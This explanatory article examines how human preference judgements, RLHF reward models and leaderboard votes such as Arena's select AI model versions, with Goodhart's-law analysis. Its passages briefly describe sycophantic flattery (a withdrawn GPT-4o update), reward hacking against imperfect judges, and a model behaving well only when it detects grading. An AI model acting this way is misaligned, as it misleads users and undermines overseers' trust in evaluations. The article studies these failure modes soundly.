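# Can human preference feedback and model comparisons steer AI toward human-compatible goals?

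## How people's judgements choose between versions of an AI model

Companies that build AI chatbots produce far more models than they release. A single training run produces a series of snapshots, engineers try variants of the training recipe, and new models eventually replace released ones. Developers have to decide which of these candidates, or versions, to keep. They rely partly on automatic tests and partly on preference judgements, which people make by picking the better of two responses, pressing a thumbs-up button, or voting on a public website. When developers apply the same selection rule round after round, the traits that win become more common in the remaining versions, a tendency called selection pressure.

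Developers rely on people's judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert calls preference data a "proxy signal". A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about, which here is whether AI systems have human-compatible goals, meaning aims that serve people's considered interests and not only their momentary approval.

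### Training against predicted judgements

Human judgement affects a model most deeply through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shi, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF as the central method for adjusting leading language models after their initial training. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in text from the internet, which is a different skill from answering requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, when asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, produced three more requests for stories.

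The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 further prompts, from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

The team used these pairs to fit a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Fitting pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's, until the gap between the two scores predicts the odds that a rater would choose one over the other (an assumption statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model). In the next stage, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method is affordable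 because no person had to read those answers, but the language model is therefore trained on predictions of the raters' judgements rather than on the judgements themselves.

Because that prediction is reliable only for responses like those the raters saw, the team added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity that training raises is

r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

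where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model in training gives to that response, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start costs about 2.3β. With a large β the model barely moves; with β near zero it is free to chase the score anywhere.

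Developers also use such scores to choose among finished versions of a model, which influences the model less than training on the scores does. In training, the score shapes every update, so the model moves towards whatever raises it, including behaviour that scores well only because of unnoticed mistakes in the reward model. When developers instead score several finished versions and keep one, they can only favour a trait that some version already has, and a choice among eight candidates carries at most three bits of information. Ouyang and colleagues used scores in both ways. Before any reinforcement learning, they chose their imitation-trained model by its reward-model score. The version they kept had trained well past the point where they would have stopped by the usual error measure, and human raters also preferred it.

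### What the early experiments found

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the idea of a learned judge to prominence in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained software agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one. Each comparison took three to five seconds. The reward model, which acted as the learned judge, was trained at the same time as the agent, and the person rated new clips as the agent's behaviour changed.

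On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 human comparisons per game the agents improved on most of the seven games but never cleared the first level of Qbert. In the best-known result, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Nobody had written a reward function for flipping. The researchers judged those clips themselves, and the evidence of success is a video.

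In another test in the same paper, the team gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. This happened because the reward model had not been trained on the kind of play the agent later developed. The comparisons came from a program that knew the true score, so errors in judgement did not cause the failure.

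These experiments showed that people can convey a goal they recognise at a glance. A backflip is over in a second, so a person judging the clip sees the whole outcome. The experiments did not test goals whose results take months to appear, or agents that could mislead the person watching.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to ordinary requests to produce InstructGPT, which did much to make the method standard. Raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, give or take 3 points, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning for the largest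 model took less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3.

The raters were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A separate group that had no part in the training preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did, so the model had not merely learned the particular tastes of the people who trained it, although both groups came through the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", and they include themselves in that group because they wrote the rating instructions. The model often hedged on simple questions, and they suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility.

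The researchers didn't follow up with the users who sent the prompts to see whether the answers helped them. They at first asked raters to flag potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because this took too much guesswork about how people would use the text. During training, raters put helpfulness to the user first, and the finished model would usually follow an instruction even when doing so could lead to harm. The 85% result is strong evidence of what raters like when they read a response, but weak evidence of any later effects.

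### Snapshots, releases and rankings

Paying people for comparisons has since become an industry. Lambert describes as small those contracts that are worth around $500,000 and deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers now also use AI models as raters and do not publish the proportions, so it is unclear to outsiders how much of the judging people still do.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta selected 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new version, the team compared snapshots and candidates on several measures, including how often the reward model scored the new responses higher than the old ones and, before launch, how often human raters preferred them. Before the public launch, human raters preferred each version to the last only 50.2% to 52.5%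 of the time. Yet over the same period, the share of comparisons the model won against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37.4% to 46.2%, which suggests that weak preferences add up when a developer selects on them repeatedly.

After launch, Meta chose between versions using live A/B tests, which give the new version to one random group of users and the current version to another, then compare what the groups do. Each group typically received 10% of traffic for a week. Meta measured how regularly people came back to chat and the depth of their engagement, meaning how much they chatted if they chatted at all. Seven of eight new versions raised engagement. The exception was version 12, which reduced depth of engagement by 2.9% even though the reward model preferred its responses to its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from real users. The team concluded that it had trained too hard against the reward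 model, and afterwards treated any such win rate above 65% as a warning. The live test revealed the reward model's error, but only relative to Meta's stated goal of engagement. Users count towards that goal by continuing to chat, without having to say that any response is good.

Other companies combine evaluation methods differently. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes testing candidate models for ChatGPT with automatic evaluations, safety tests, hands-on "vibe checks" by experienced staff, and then a small A/B test that looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. OpenAI wrote this after withdrawing a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered people, even though users in the A/B test had liked it. xAI ran blind comparisons on live traffic for two weeks before announcing a new model in November 2025. Its *Grok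 4.1* (2025) reports that users preferred the new model to the previous version 64.78% of the time.

The same announcement gave even more prominence to a public contest on Arena, a site then called LMArena. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a chess-style rating. Grok 4.1 entered at the top, 31 points ahead of the best rival from another company; its predecessor had ranked 33rd. VentureBeat noted that the lead was brief. The press also compares models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were back in AI's "elite ranks", partly citing Grok 4.6's score on one closely watched index, which was level with an OpenAI model's. Such rankings don't change any model's parameters, but they bring attention and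 prestige, and a developer who wants either has a reason to build the next version with the ranking in mind.

### What selection by preference is supposed to achieve

The hope is that human feedback can do more than make chatbots pleasant. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are. His third principle, as he restates it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour". If he is right, every comparison, click and vote is evidence about what people want, and companies now collect such evidence from millions of people.

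Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose a way to use human judgements to train systems more capable than the people judging them. They assume that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. Someone who could never design a bridge, for example, may still be able to tell that it stands. Where evaluation becomes too hard, agents trained this way could help people judge a more capable agent, which could in turn help them judge the next. The researchers say this research direction is not guaranteed to succeed, and they set aside the question of whose preferences should count.

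Russell's principle, however, is more demanding than current practice. By "preferences" he means everything a person might care about, far into the future, and his machine treats behaviour as evidence of them. Because the machine remains uncertain about those preferences, it has reason to defer to people and to let them switch it off. Christiano and colleagues presented their method as a special case of the framework that Russell helped to develop, one in which the human can act only by stating preferences. But RLHF as developers usually practise it reduces the evidence to a score and trains the model to raise that score. Russell illustrates the danger with a social media feed that maximises clicks, which are also a form of human behaviour, and, he argues, learns to make its users more predictable. His principle supports learning from behaviour, but not maximising a measure of it.

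Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, then votes on its answer. Her vote records only whether she approved of the answer. Whether it left her better off two years later, and what the system was aiming at when it wrote it, have to be inferred. Approval is an imperfect guide to benefit, because she may like encouragement and be annoyed by honest advice. The system may have been aiming at her interests, her good opinion or a high score from whatever was grading it. Even a system that aims only at a high score can advise her well, as long as good advice is what scores.

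Philosophers distinguished what people approve of from what benefits them before chatbots were common. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats what a person instructs, intends, prefers and values as separate possible targets for an AI system. *Position* (2024), a survey that builds on Gabriel's scheme, gives the standard objections to using preferences inferred from behaviour: people want things that harm them, and they adapt their wants to what they can get. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of clicking a link, which may not benefit the person who clicks or reflect what that person values.

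A system's aims are hard to determine. Leike and colleagues distinguish a reward model that captures the user's intentions from an agent that acts on them, and success with the reward model does not guarantee success with the agent. The InstructGPT team faced a similar difficulty. They wanted an honest model, but honesty depends on whether a model's statements match its beliefs. They couldn't read its beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. Comparing responses has the same limit, since raters see what a model wrote but have to guess what it was aiming for.

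Two questions remain about selecting AI models by preference judgement. The first is whether it aligns them, by giving them human-compatible goals and not just agreeable behaviour. The second is whether it can produce advanced AI. That would require people's judgements to stay informative about work that no rater could do, and to compete with rewards that can be checked without human opinion, such as a passed software test or a verified proof.

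## How side-by-side votes become a score

Arena, the site where Grok 4.1 took first place in November 2025, is the best-known public source of preference judgements about AI models. Visitors can ask two anonymous models anything. After reading both answers, a visitor picks one, clicks "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model does better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, and the site draws two new models after each vote.

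Researchers at three Californian universities began collecting these votes in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people by January 2024, with 77% of the conversations in English. The researchers asked people to compare answers rather than grade them, because so many different people would be unlikely to grade by the same standard. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says that a model needs at least 1,000 votes before its score appears, and that companies can also test unreleased versions privately.

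### From votes to points

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF applies to single responses. Arena instead gives each AI model one score for its overall strength. On Arena's scale, which copies the one used in chess, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are the two models' scores. A computer searches for the set of scores that makes the votes people actually cast most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

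*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed the top text model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 1507 points and the tenth, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, at 1492 in the first week of September 2026. The exponent is (1492 − 1507)/400, or −0.0375. Ten to that power is about 0.917, and 1/(1 + 0.917) is about 0.52, so the leader would win only about 52 votes in 100 against the tenth model. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 400-point lead means 91%. The 31-point lead that xAI announced for Grok 4.1 comes to about 54%. Gaps were wider on Arena's separate leaderboard for building web pages, where 109 points separated first place from third.

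The formula also applies to pairs of models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of their battles. This lets Arena rank many models without running every matchup repeatedly, but it assumes that preferences add up in this way.

Many people still call the scores Elo ratings, after the chess rating system that Arena originally used. Elo adjusts two players' ratings after every game, by an amount the system's operator has to choose, and Michigan Engineering (2025) notes that the right settings for AI are not always obvious. Arena now calculates the scores by fitting a model to all the votes at once. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that game-by-game updates never settle on the competitors' true strengths, whereas a fit to all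 the votes does, if true strengths exist.

Each score has a margin of error. Claude Fable 5's was plus or minus 5 points, based on 27,189 votes, while a newer model in third place scored 1504, plus or minus 11, from only 2,906 votes. Since November 2025, Arena has published a range of possible ranks beside each model's rank, based on which models' margins overlap. By that rule, the leader of the September top ten could rank anywhere from first to sixth. But its margin did not overlap with the tenth model's, so its lead over that model was probably real, though tiny.

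Votes can be unreliable even when the margin is narrow. To check their quality, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the answers from 160 past battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and from more battles between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students did not know which model wrote each answer. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

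These mistakes favoured the weaker model. Voters gave GPT-4-Turbo 81% of its battles with Llama-2-13B, while the student judges gave it 89% and 87%. On Arena's scale, an 81% win rate is a lead of about 250 points and 89% is a lead of about 370, so the quick votes understated how much better the stronger model was.

### Correcting for style and position

Voters also respond to qualities that have little to do with whether an answer is right. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high. They imagined one model that is accurate but terse, and another that is less accurate but writes long, well-formatted answers. If voters like the formatting, the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can only count that preference as extra strength for the second model.

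Their solution, called style control, adds a term to the calculation:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (difference in style)

The style differences cover length and the number of headings, bold phrases and lists, each with its own γ. The fit estimates the γ values and the models' strengths from the same votes. It can separate the effect of style from strength because a model writes more than its opponent in some battles and less in others. Suppose a wordy model leads a rival by 50 points, and voters' preference for its usual extra length adds 30 of them. The fit then attributes those 30 points to length, which reduces the lead to 20.

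Length mattered far more than any kind of formatting. When the rankings controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Arena used the same method in May 2026. Two months earlier, it had begun interrupting 10% of its ordinary one-model chats with a battle between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two biases in the resulting votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit, which now estimates these effects separately from the models' scores. The company bias was probably the greater threat to fairness, because it helps companies whose models people already choose to chat with. A preference for the left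 helps every model equally often if the site assigns sides at random.

This method can remove only the biases that somebody has named and measured. In 2025 Arena extended style control to emoji and tone, using a Gemini model to rate each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Correcting for this lowered the scores of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4, and raised the score of Claude 3.7. Until then, a cheerful tone could raise a model's score even with style control on. The method still doesn't correct for factual errors that voters overlook, because someone would first have to find the errors.

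Li and colleagues point out that style control may also take away points a model deserved, because explaining the reasoning step by step can make an answer both longer and better. They acknowledge that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation. In August 2025, Arena turned off style control by default on its web-search leaderboard after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

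### How few votes can change the leader

Rankings are more fragile than the scores behind them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. There were too many combinations to test, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two swapped the first- and second-place models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these previews had lost to a far weaker model (ranked 43rd and 45th, respectively). Removing three votes changed the top five.

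Senior author Tamara Broderick told MIT News in *Study* that voters may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

The finding is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers looked for the most damaging votes. When they removed 1% of the votes (about 575) at random, the leader kept its place in 77% of trials. Two votes can reverse only a very small gap, and the GPT-4 previews were almost level. Close contests elsewhere are fragile too. Removing 17 of almost 110,000 NBA basketball games changed the top team. MT-Bench, a test with 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much less sensitive. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, but the gaps between models may have been wider because it compared only six.

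Rankings are more stable when they account for margins of error. When Huang and colleagues ranked models by overlapping margins, as LMArena has done, they had to remove 29 votes to change which models shared first place. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a reply to other critics, LMArena says that when a company submits the same model twice, the two scores differ by no more than the margin of error would predict. LMArena has also published its ranking code, so outsiders can recalculate scores from the votes it releases. Since September 2025 it has discarded votes from people whose voting looks statistically abnormal, although this would not catch an ordinary visitor's single misclick.

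If two versions of a model score within a few points of each other, a few votes could decide which one the developer keeps. Over many rounds, these chance effects should partly cancel out, but if voters consistently prefer long or cheerful answers, their votes would keep favoring versions that give them.

### Circular preferences and repeated prompts

More votes would make the ranking steadier, but they would not help if a single number per model cannot represent people's preferences. Bradley–Terry gives each model one score, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the scores imply that A usually beats C. With real preferences, C can usually beat A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons.

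A voter might pick the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and otherwise pick the more readable one. Suppose answer B is slightly more readable and slightly less accurate than A, and C differs from B in the same way. The voter prefers B to A and C to B. But the difference in accuracy between A and C is large enough to be obvious, so the voter prefers A to C.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a crowd's majority preferences can form a circle even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third prefer B, C, A, and the rest prefer C, A, B. Then A beats B in two-thirds of votes, B beats C in two-thirds, and C beats A in two-thirds. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models the same score, so it wrongly predicts an even split for every pair and hides the disagreement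 between the three groups.

It is hard to tell how common real circles are on Arena. The win rates that Chiang and colleagues published contain a circle in which Mixtral 8x7B won 51% of its battles with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo won 51% against Claude 2.1, and Claude 2.1 won 52% against Mixtral. Each pair had between 351 and 869 battles, so margins this small could easily be luck. *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017) notes that circles often turn up even in data generated by the Bradley–Terry formula, especially when competitors are closely matched. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports that a more flexible method can capture circular preferences that Bradley–Terry reward models cannot, but the test used data constructed to be circular.

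Scores also depend on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues used an AI judge to compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53% on recommending films. On Arena's scale, its lead was almost 600 points for the games and about 20 for the films. An overall score combines such gaps according to how often visitors ask about each topic.

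Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested what happens when some prompts appear too often. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 17 models' answers to 500 prompts. It also ranked first, and the researchers warn that it may have favoured itself. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini had done badly. After 250 copies, it fell well down the Elo ranking, although neither the models nor their answers had changed.

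The team also simulated how such a ranking could shape the development of new models. They represented each model as a set of skill levels and each prompt as a mixture of skills, and in every round they added a model that would take first place. Over 32 runs, the models improved mainly in the skills most common in the original prompts, because that was the fastest way to raise an average. The choice of prompts created this selection pressure even without errors of judgement. The simulation shows a tendency but not its strength in practice, because real developers have aims besides their rating.

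Liu and colleagues propose a rating based on game theory. One player chooses prompts that separate the models, two others choose models to compete, and the rating depends on the players' best strategies. Adding copies of a prompt gives no player a new option, and the Gemini model stayed first even with 500 copies added.

Arena handles repetition more simply. Since July 2025 it has capped the number of votes it keeps for each of the most frequent prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. The cap may miss reworded versions of the same request, but it is not clear that Arena should discount those. If thousands of people want help with a cover letter, perhaps cover letters should count for more. Liu and colleagues accept that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory.

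### What a score predicts

An Arena score predicts the next vote if the next voter and prompt resemble the earlier ones. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and they warned that prompts typed into a chat site may not represent professional use. They measured how helpful answers seemed, but not how safe they were. The prompts can also change while the models stay the same. When Arena began counting battles from its ordinary chats in May 2026, it noted that these battles had longer and harder prompts and more coding, and that scores might shift slightly.

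In September, Claude Fable 5 led the tenth model by 15 points, so such a visitor had about a 52% chance of preferring Claude's answer.

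## Theory: what happens when versions are chosen by an imperfect measure

Choosing versions by votes or scores improves them only while higher-scoring versions tend to be better, and the choosing itself can weaken that connection. People call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the later wording that most people quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

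Choosing models by an imperfect measure can improve them, leave them unchanged or make them worse, depending on how the measure is flawed.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that selecting by an imperfect measure can go wrong, the mildest of which is regressional Goodhart. Every imperfect measure mixes the goal with something else, so a developer who picks the highest score also picks whatever else raised it. For example, the version with the best vote share probably owes part of its lead to lucky votes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest kind to beat, because anyone who expects it can discount the winner's score. The discount makes the developer's estimate more accurate, but if the votes were equally noisy for every version, the same version still wins.

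Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held among ordinary candidates breaks down among extreme ones. For example, longer answers may usually be more informative, but the version that writes the longest answers out of a thousand is probably padding them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's data. This is how the Pong agent came to repeat one volley endlessly.

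In causal Goodhart, the score and the goal rise together only because of how the system normally works, and acting on the score directly breaks the link. Careful answers may tend to have clear headings, but training a version to add headings does not make it careful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from a working product. After a change to the system's prompt, its explanations used vocabulary that an automatic judge scored highly. The share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

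Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. A company that wants publicity can tune a version to please a leaderboard's voters, and a capable enough model could behave well only when it detects that someone is grading it.

The first two mechanisms can arise even if a developer only picks among finished versions, but the causal kind requires the developer to intervene in the system, as training does. The categories are loose. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because random noise makes choosing less effective, but choosing becomes counterproductive only if the error is related to the goal.

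### Choosing the most approved of 27 versions

Suppose people's approval of a model is the sum of its quality and its surface appeal. Surface appeal is whatever wins votes without helping the user, such as compliments or a confident tone. A developer makes 27 versions, the number of private variants Meta tested on Arena before it released Llama 4, and keeps the one with the highest approval.

Assume that both parts follow a bell curve across the versions. The standard deviation describes how widely a quantity varies around its average, and one unit here is the standard deviation of quality. On average, the best of 27 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The part of the winner's lead that comes from quality is

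quality's share = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of quality (the standard deviation squared), b is the variance of appeal, and c is their covariance, which is negative when versions with more appeal tend to have less quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula for independent parts, where c is zero, and Majka and El-Mhamdi extend it to related ones.

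In the first case, quality and appeal are independent and each has a variance of 1. Approval then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the winner's approval is about 2.8 above average. Quality accounts for half of the variance, so the winner gains about 1.4 in quality and 1.4 in appeal.

If appeal varies twice as much as quality, its variance is 4 and approval's standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. The winner then leads by about 4.5 in approval, but only a fifth of that lead comes from quality. Approval improves much more than in the previous case, while quality improves less.

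In the final case, appeal is still twice as variable as quality, but its correlation with quality is −0.75. The covariance is −0.75 × 1 × 2 = −1.5, and approval's variance falls to 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. Quality's share is (1 − 1.5)/2, or −0.25. The winner is again about 2.8 above average in approval, but its quality is 0.7 below average.

| Spread of appeal | Correlation with quality | Winner's approval | Winner's quality | Winner's appeal |
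|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2.8 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| 2 | 0 | +4.5 | +0.9 | +3.6 |
| 2 | −0.75 | +2.8 | −0.7 | +3.5 |

A developer who looks only at approval cannot distinguish the first row from the last.

Flattery fits the last row if it wins approval by making the advice worse. For example, a version might praise the woman's plan to invest in her friend's restaurant and leave out the risks, an omission that makes the answer more pleasing but less useful. A version that compliments her and still explains the risks fits one of the first two rows, where the developer gets some extra charm and some extra quality. The table's numbers are invented, so they show only that choosing by approval can lower quality. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does so for real models.

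Quality falls only if a + c is negative. For that to happen, the correlation between quality and appeal must be below the negative of the ratio of quality's spread to appeal's spread. If appeal's spread is twice that of quality, the correlation must be below −0.5. If the spreads are equal, it would have to be below −1, which is impossible. Appeal must therefore vary more than quality and be negatively correlated with it. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, and find that selection then keeps improving the goal, an outcome they call benign.

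By this reasoning, approval should be a better guide when the candidates differ greatly in quality, as GPT-3 and InstructGPT did, than when they are about equally good and differ mainly in style. Developers who compare small variations on the same training recipe are probably closer to the second case.

Testing more versions makes the gain or loss in quality larger. The best of 1,000 draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, instead of 2.0. The gain in the second row of the table would grow from 0.9 to about 1.4, and the loss in the third row from 0.7 to about 1.1.

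### When more selection stops helping

In this example, quality changes in a straight line as the developer selects harder. Selecting on a real measure can improve quality at first and then reduce it, which is called overoptimisation. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school maths problems rose and then fell as a system picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, bell-shaped noise cannot produce such a fall, because under their formula true quality always rises with the score. They suspect that extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible.

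*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Under the paper's assumptions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

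They also offer a procedure for finding when to stop, which requires comparing the scores with some measurements of true quality. Such measurements are feasible for maths problems, which have known answers, but much harder to get for advice whose results take two years to appear.

To say how hard a developer is selecting, researchers often use the formula for best-of-n, the method of drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. They measure how far the method shifts the mix of outputs away from what the model would ordinarily produce. This is the average of the same logarithm that appears in the RLHF penalty, and for best-of-n it is at most

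ln n − (n − 1)/n

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 27 candidates this gives 3.30 − 0.96, or about 2.33, which roughly corresponds to making the selected outputs ten times as likely as before. For 1,000 candidates it gives 5.9, and for 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried, about 10. Each doubling of n adds only about 0.7.

Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper limit. If a model has two possible answers and gives each half the time, even a million draws can at most make the better one certain, a shift of 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when the same candidate is unlikely to turn up twice. The paper also shows that the winner beats a fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 96% for 27 candidates. That comparison uses the same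 score that was used to pick the winner, so a 96% win rate need not mean a better model.

The formula is a poor guide to how much harm selection will do. Gao and colleagues found that, for a similar improvement, reinforcement learning moves a model much further than best-of-n, so the figures are not comparable between methods. Wahi adds that a long move can be harmless if the score stays accurate throughout, and that even a short move can do damage if it favours a flaw that was already present.

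Choosing the top-scoring version can also select rare flaws without any learning. Suppose one version in 100 has a defect that earns it the top score. A developer who makes a single version has a 1% chance of ending up with the defect. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 27 versions has a 24% chance, and one who keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 is almost certain to end up with it.

### Rare but enormous errors

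The damage such flaws do depends partly on how large the errors in a score can get. Adult heights have a light tail, meaning that extreme values become rare so quickly that nobody is ten metres tall. Financial returns have a heavy tail, so a single extreme day can outweigh years of ordinary ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this difference matters a great deal when a score is the sum of true quality and error.

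Suppose a developer accepts only candidates that score above a threshold, and keeps raising it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted candidates rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, the average eventually falls back to what it was without selection, because an extremely high score then most likely comes from a large error in scoring an ordinary candidate. "Catastrophic" here means only that selection achieves nothing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law and reserve "strong" for cases in which optimizing the measure does harm.

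The RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model does not reliably prevent this. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a score of 100,000 to an answer that the starting model produces once in a million times. A model that learns to give this answer once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 100, even if its other answers are no better, and its measured drift is less than 0.01.

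Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a Llama chat model, and used an algorithm to search for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one plot was ambiguous, and the search found no text with a score high enough to cause the problem. The models were small by today's standards, and the team could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Still, the results give reason to doubt that heavy tails explain the overoptimisation that researchers have already seen.

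A measure with a fixed maximum cannot produce enormous errors either. A vote share, for example, never exceeds 100%, however much voters like a flattering answer. But a capped score can still be inaccurate, and the reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice, and that this explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

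They give an example in which scores are right on average at every level of quality but noisy only for mediocre candidates. Excellent candidates get accurate scores, while some mediocre ones get scores that are far too high by luck, so almost all the highest scores go to mediocre candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harsher case in which large errors tend to accompany low quality. Selection then drives quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. For preference judgements, how appeal relates to quality probably matters more than the tail.

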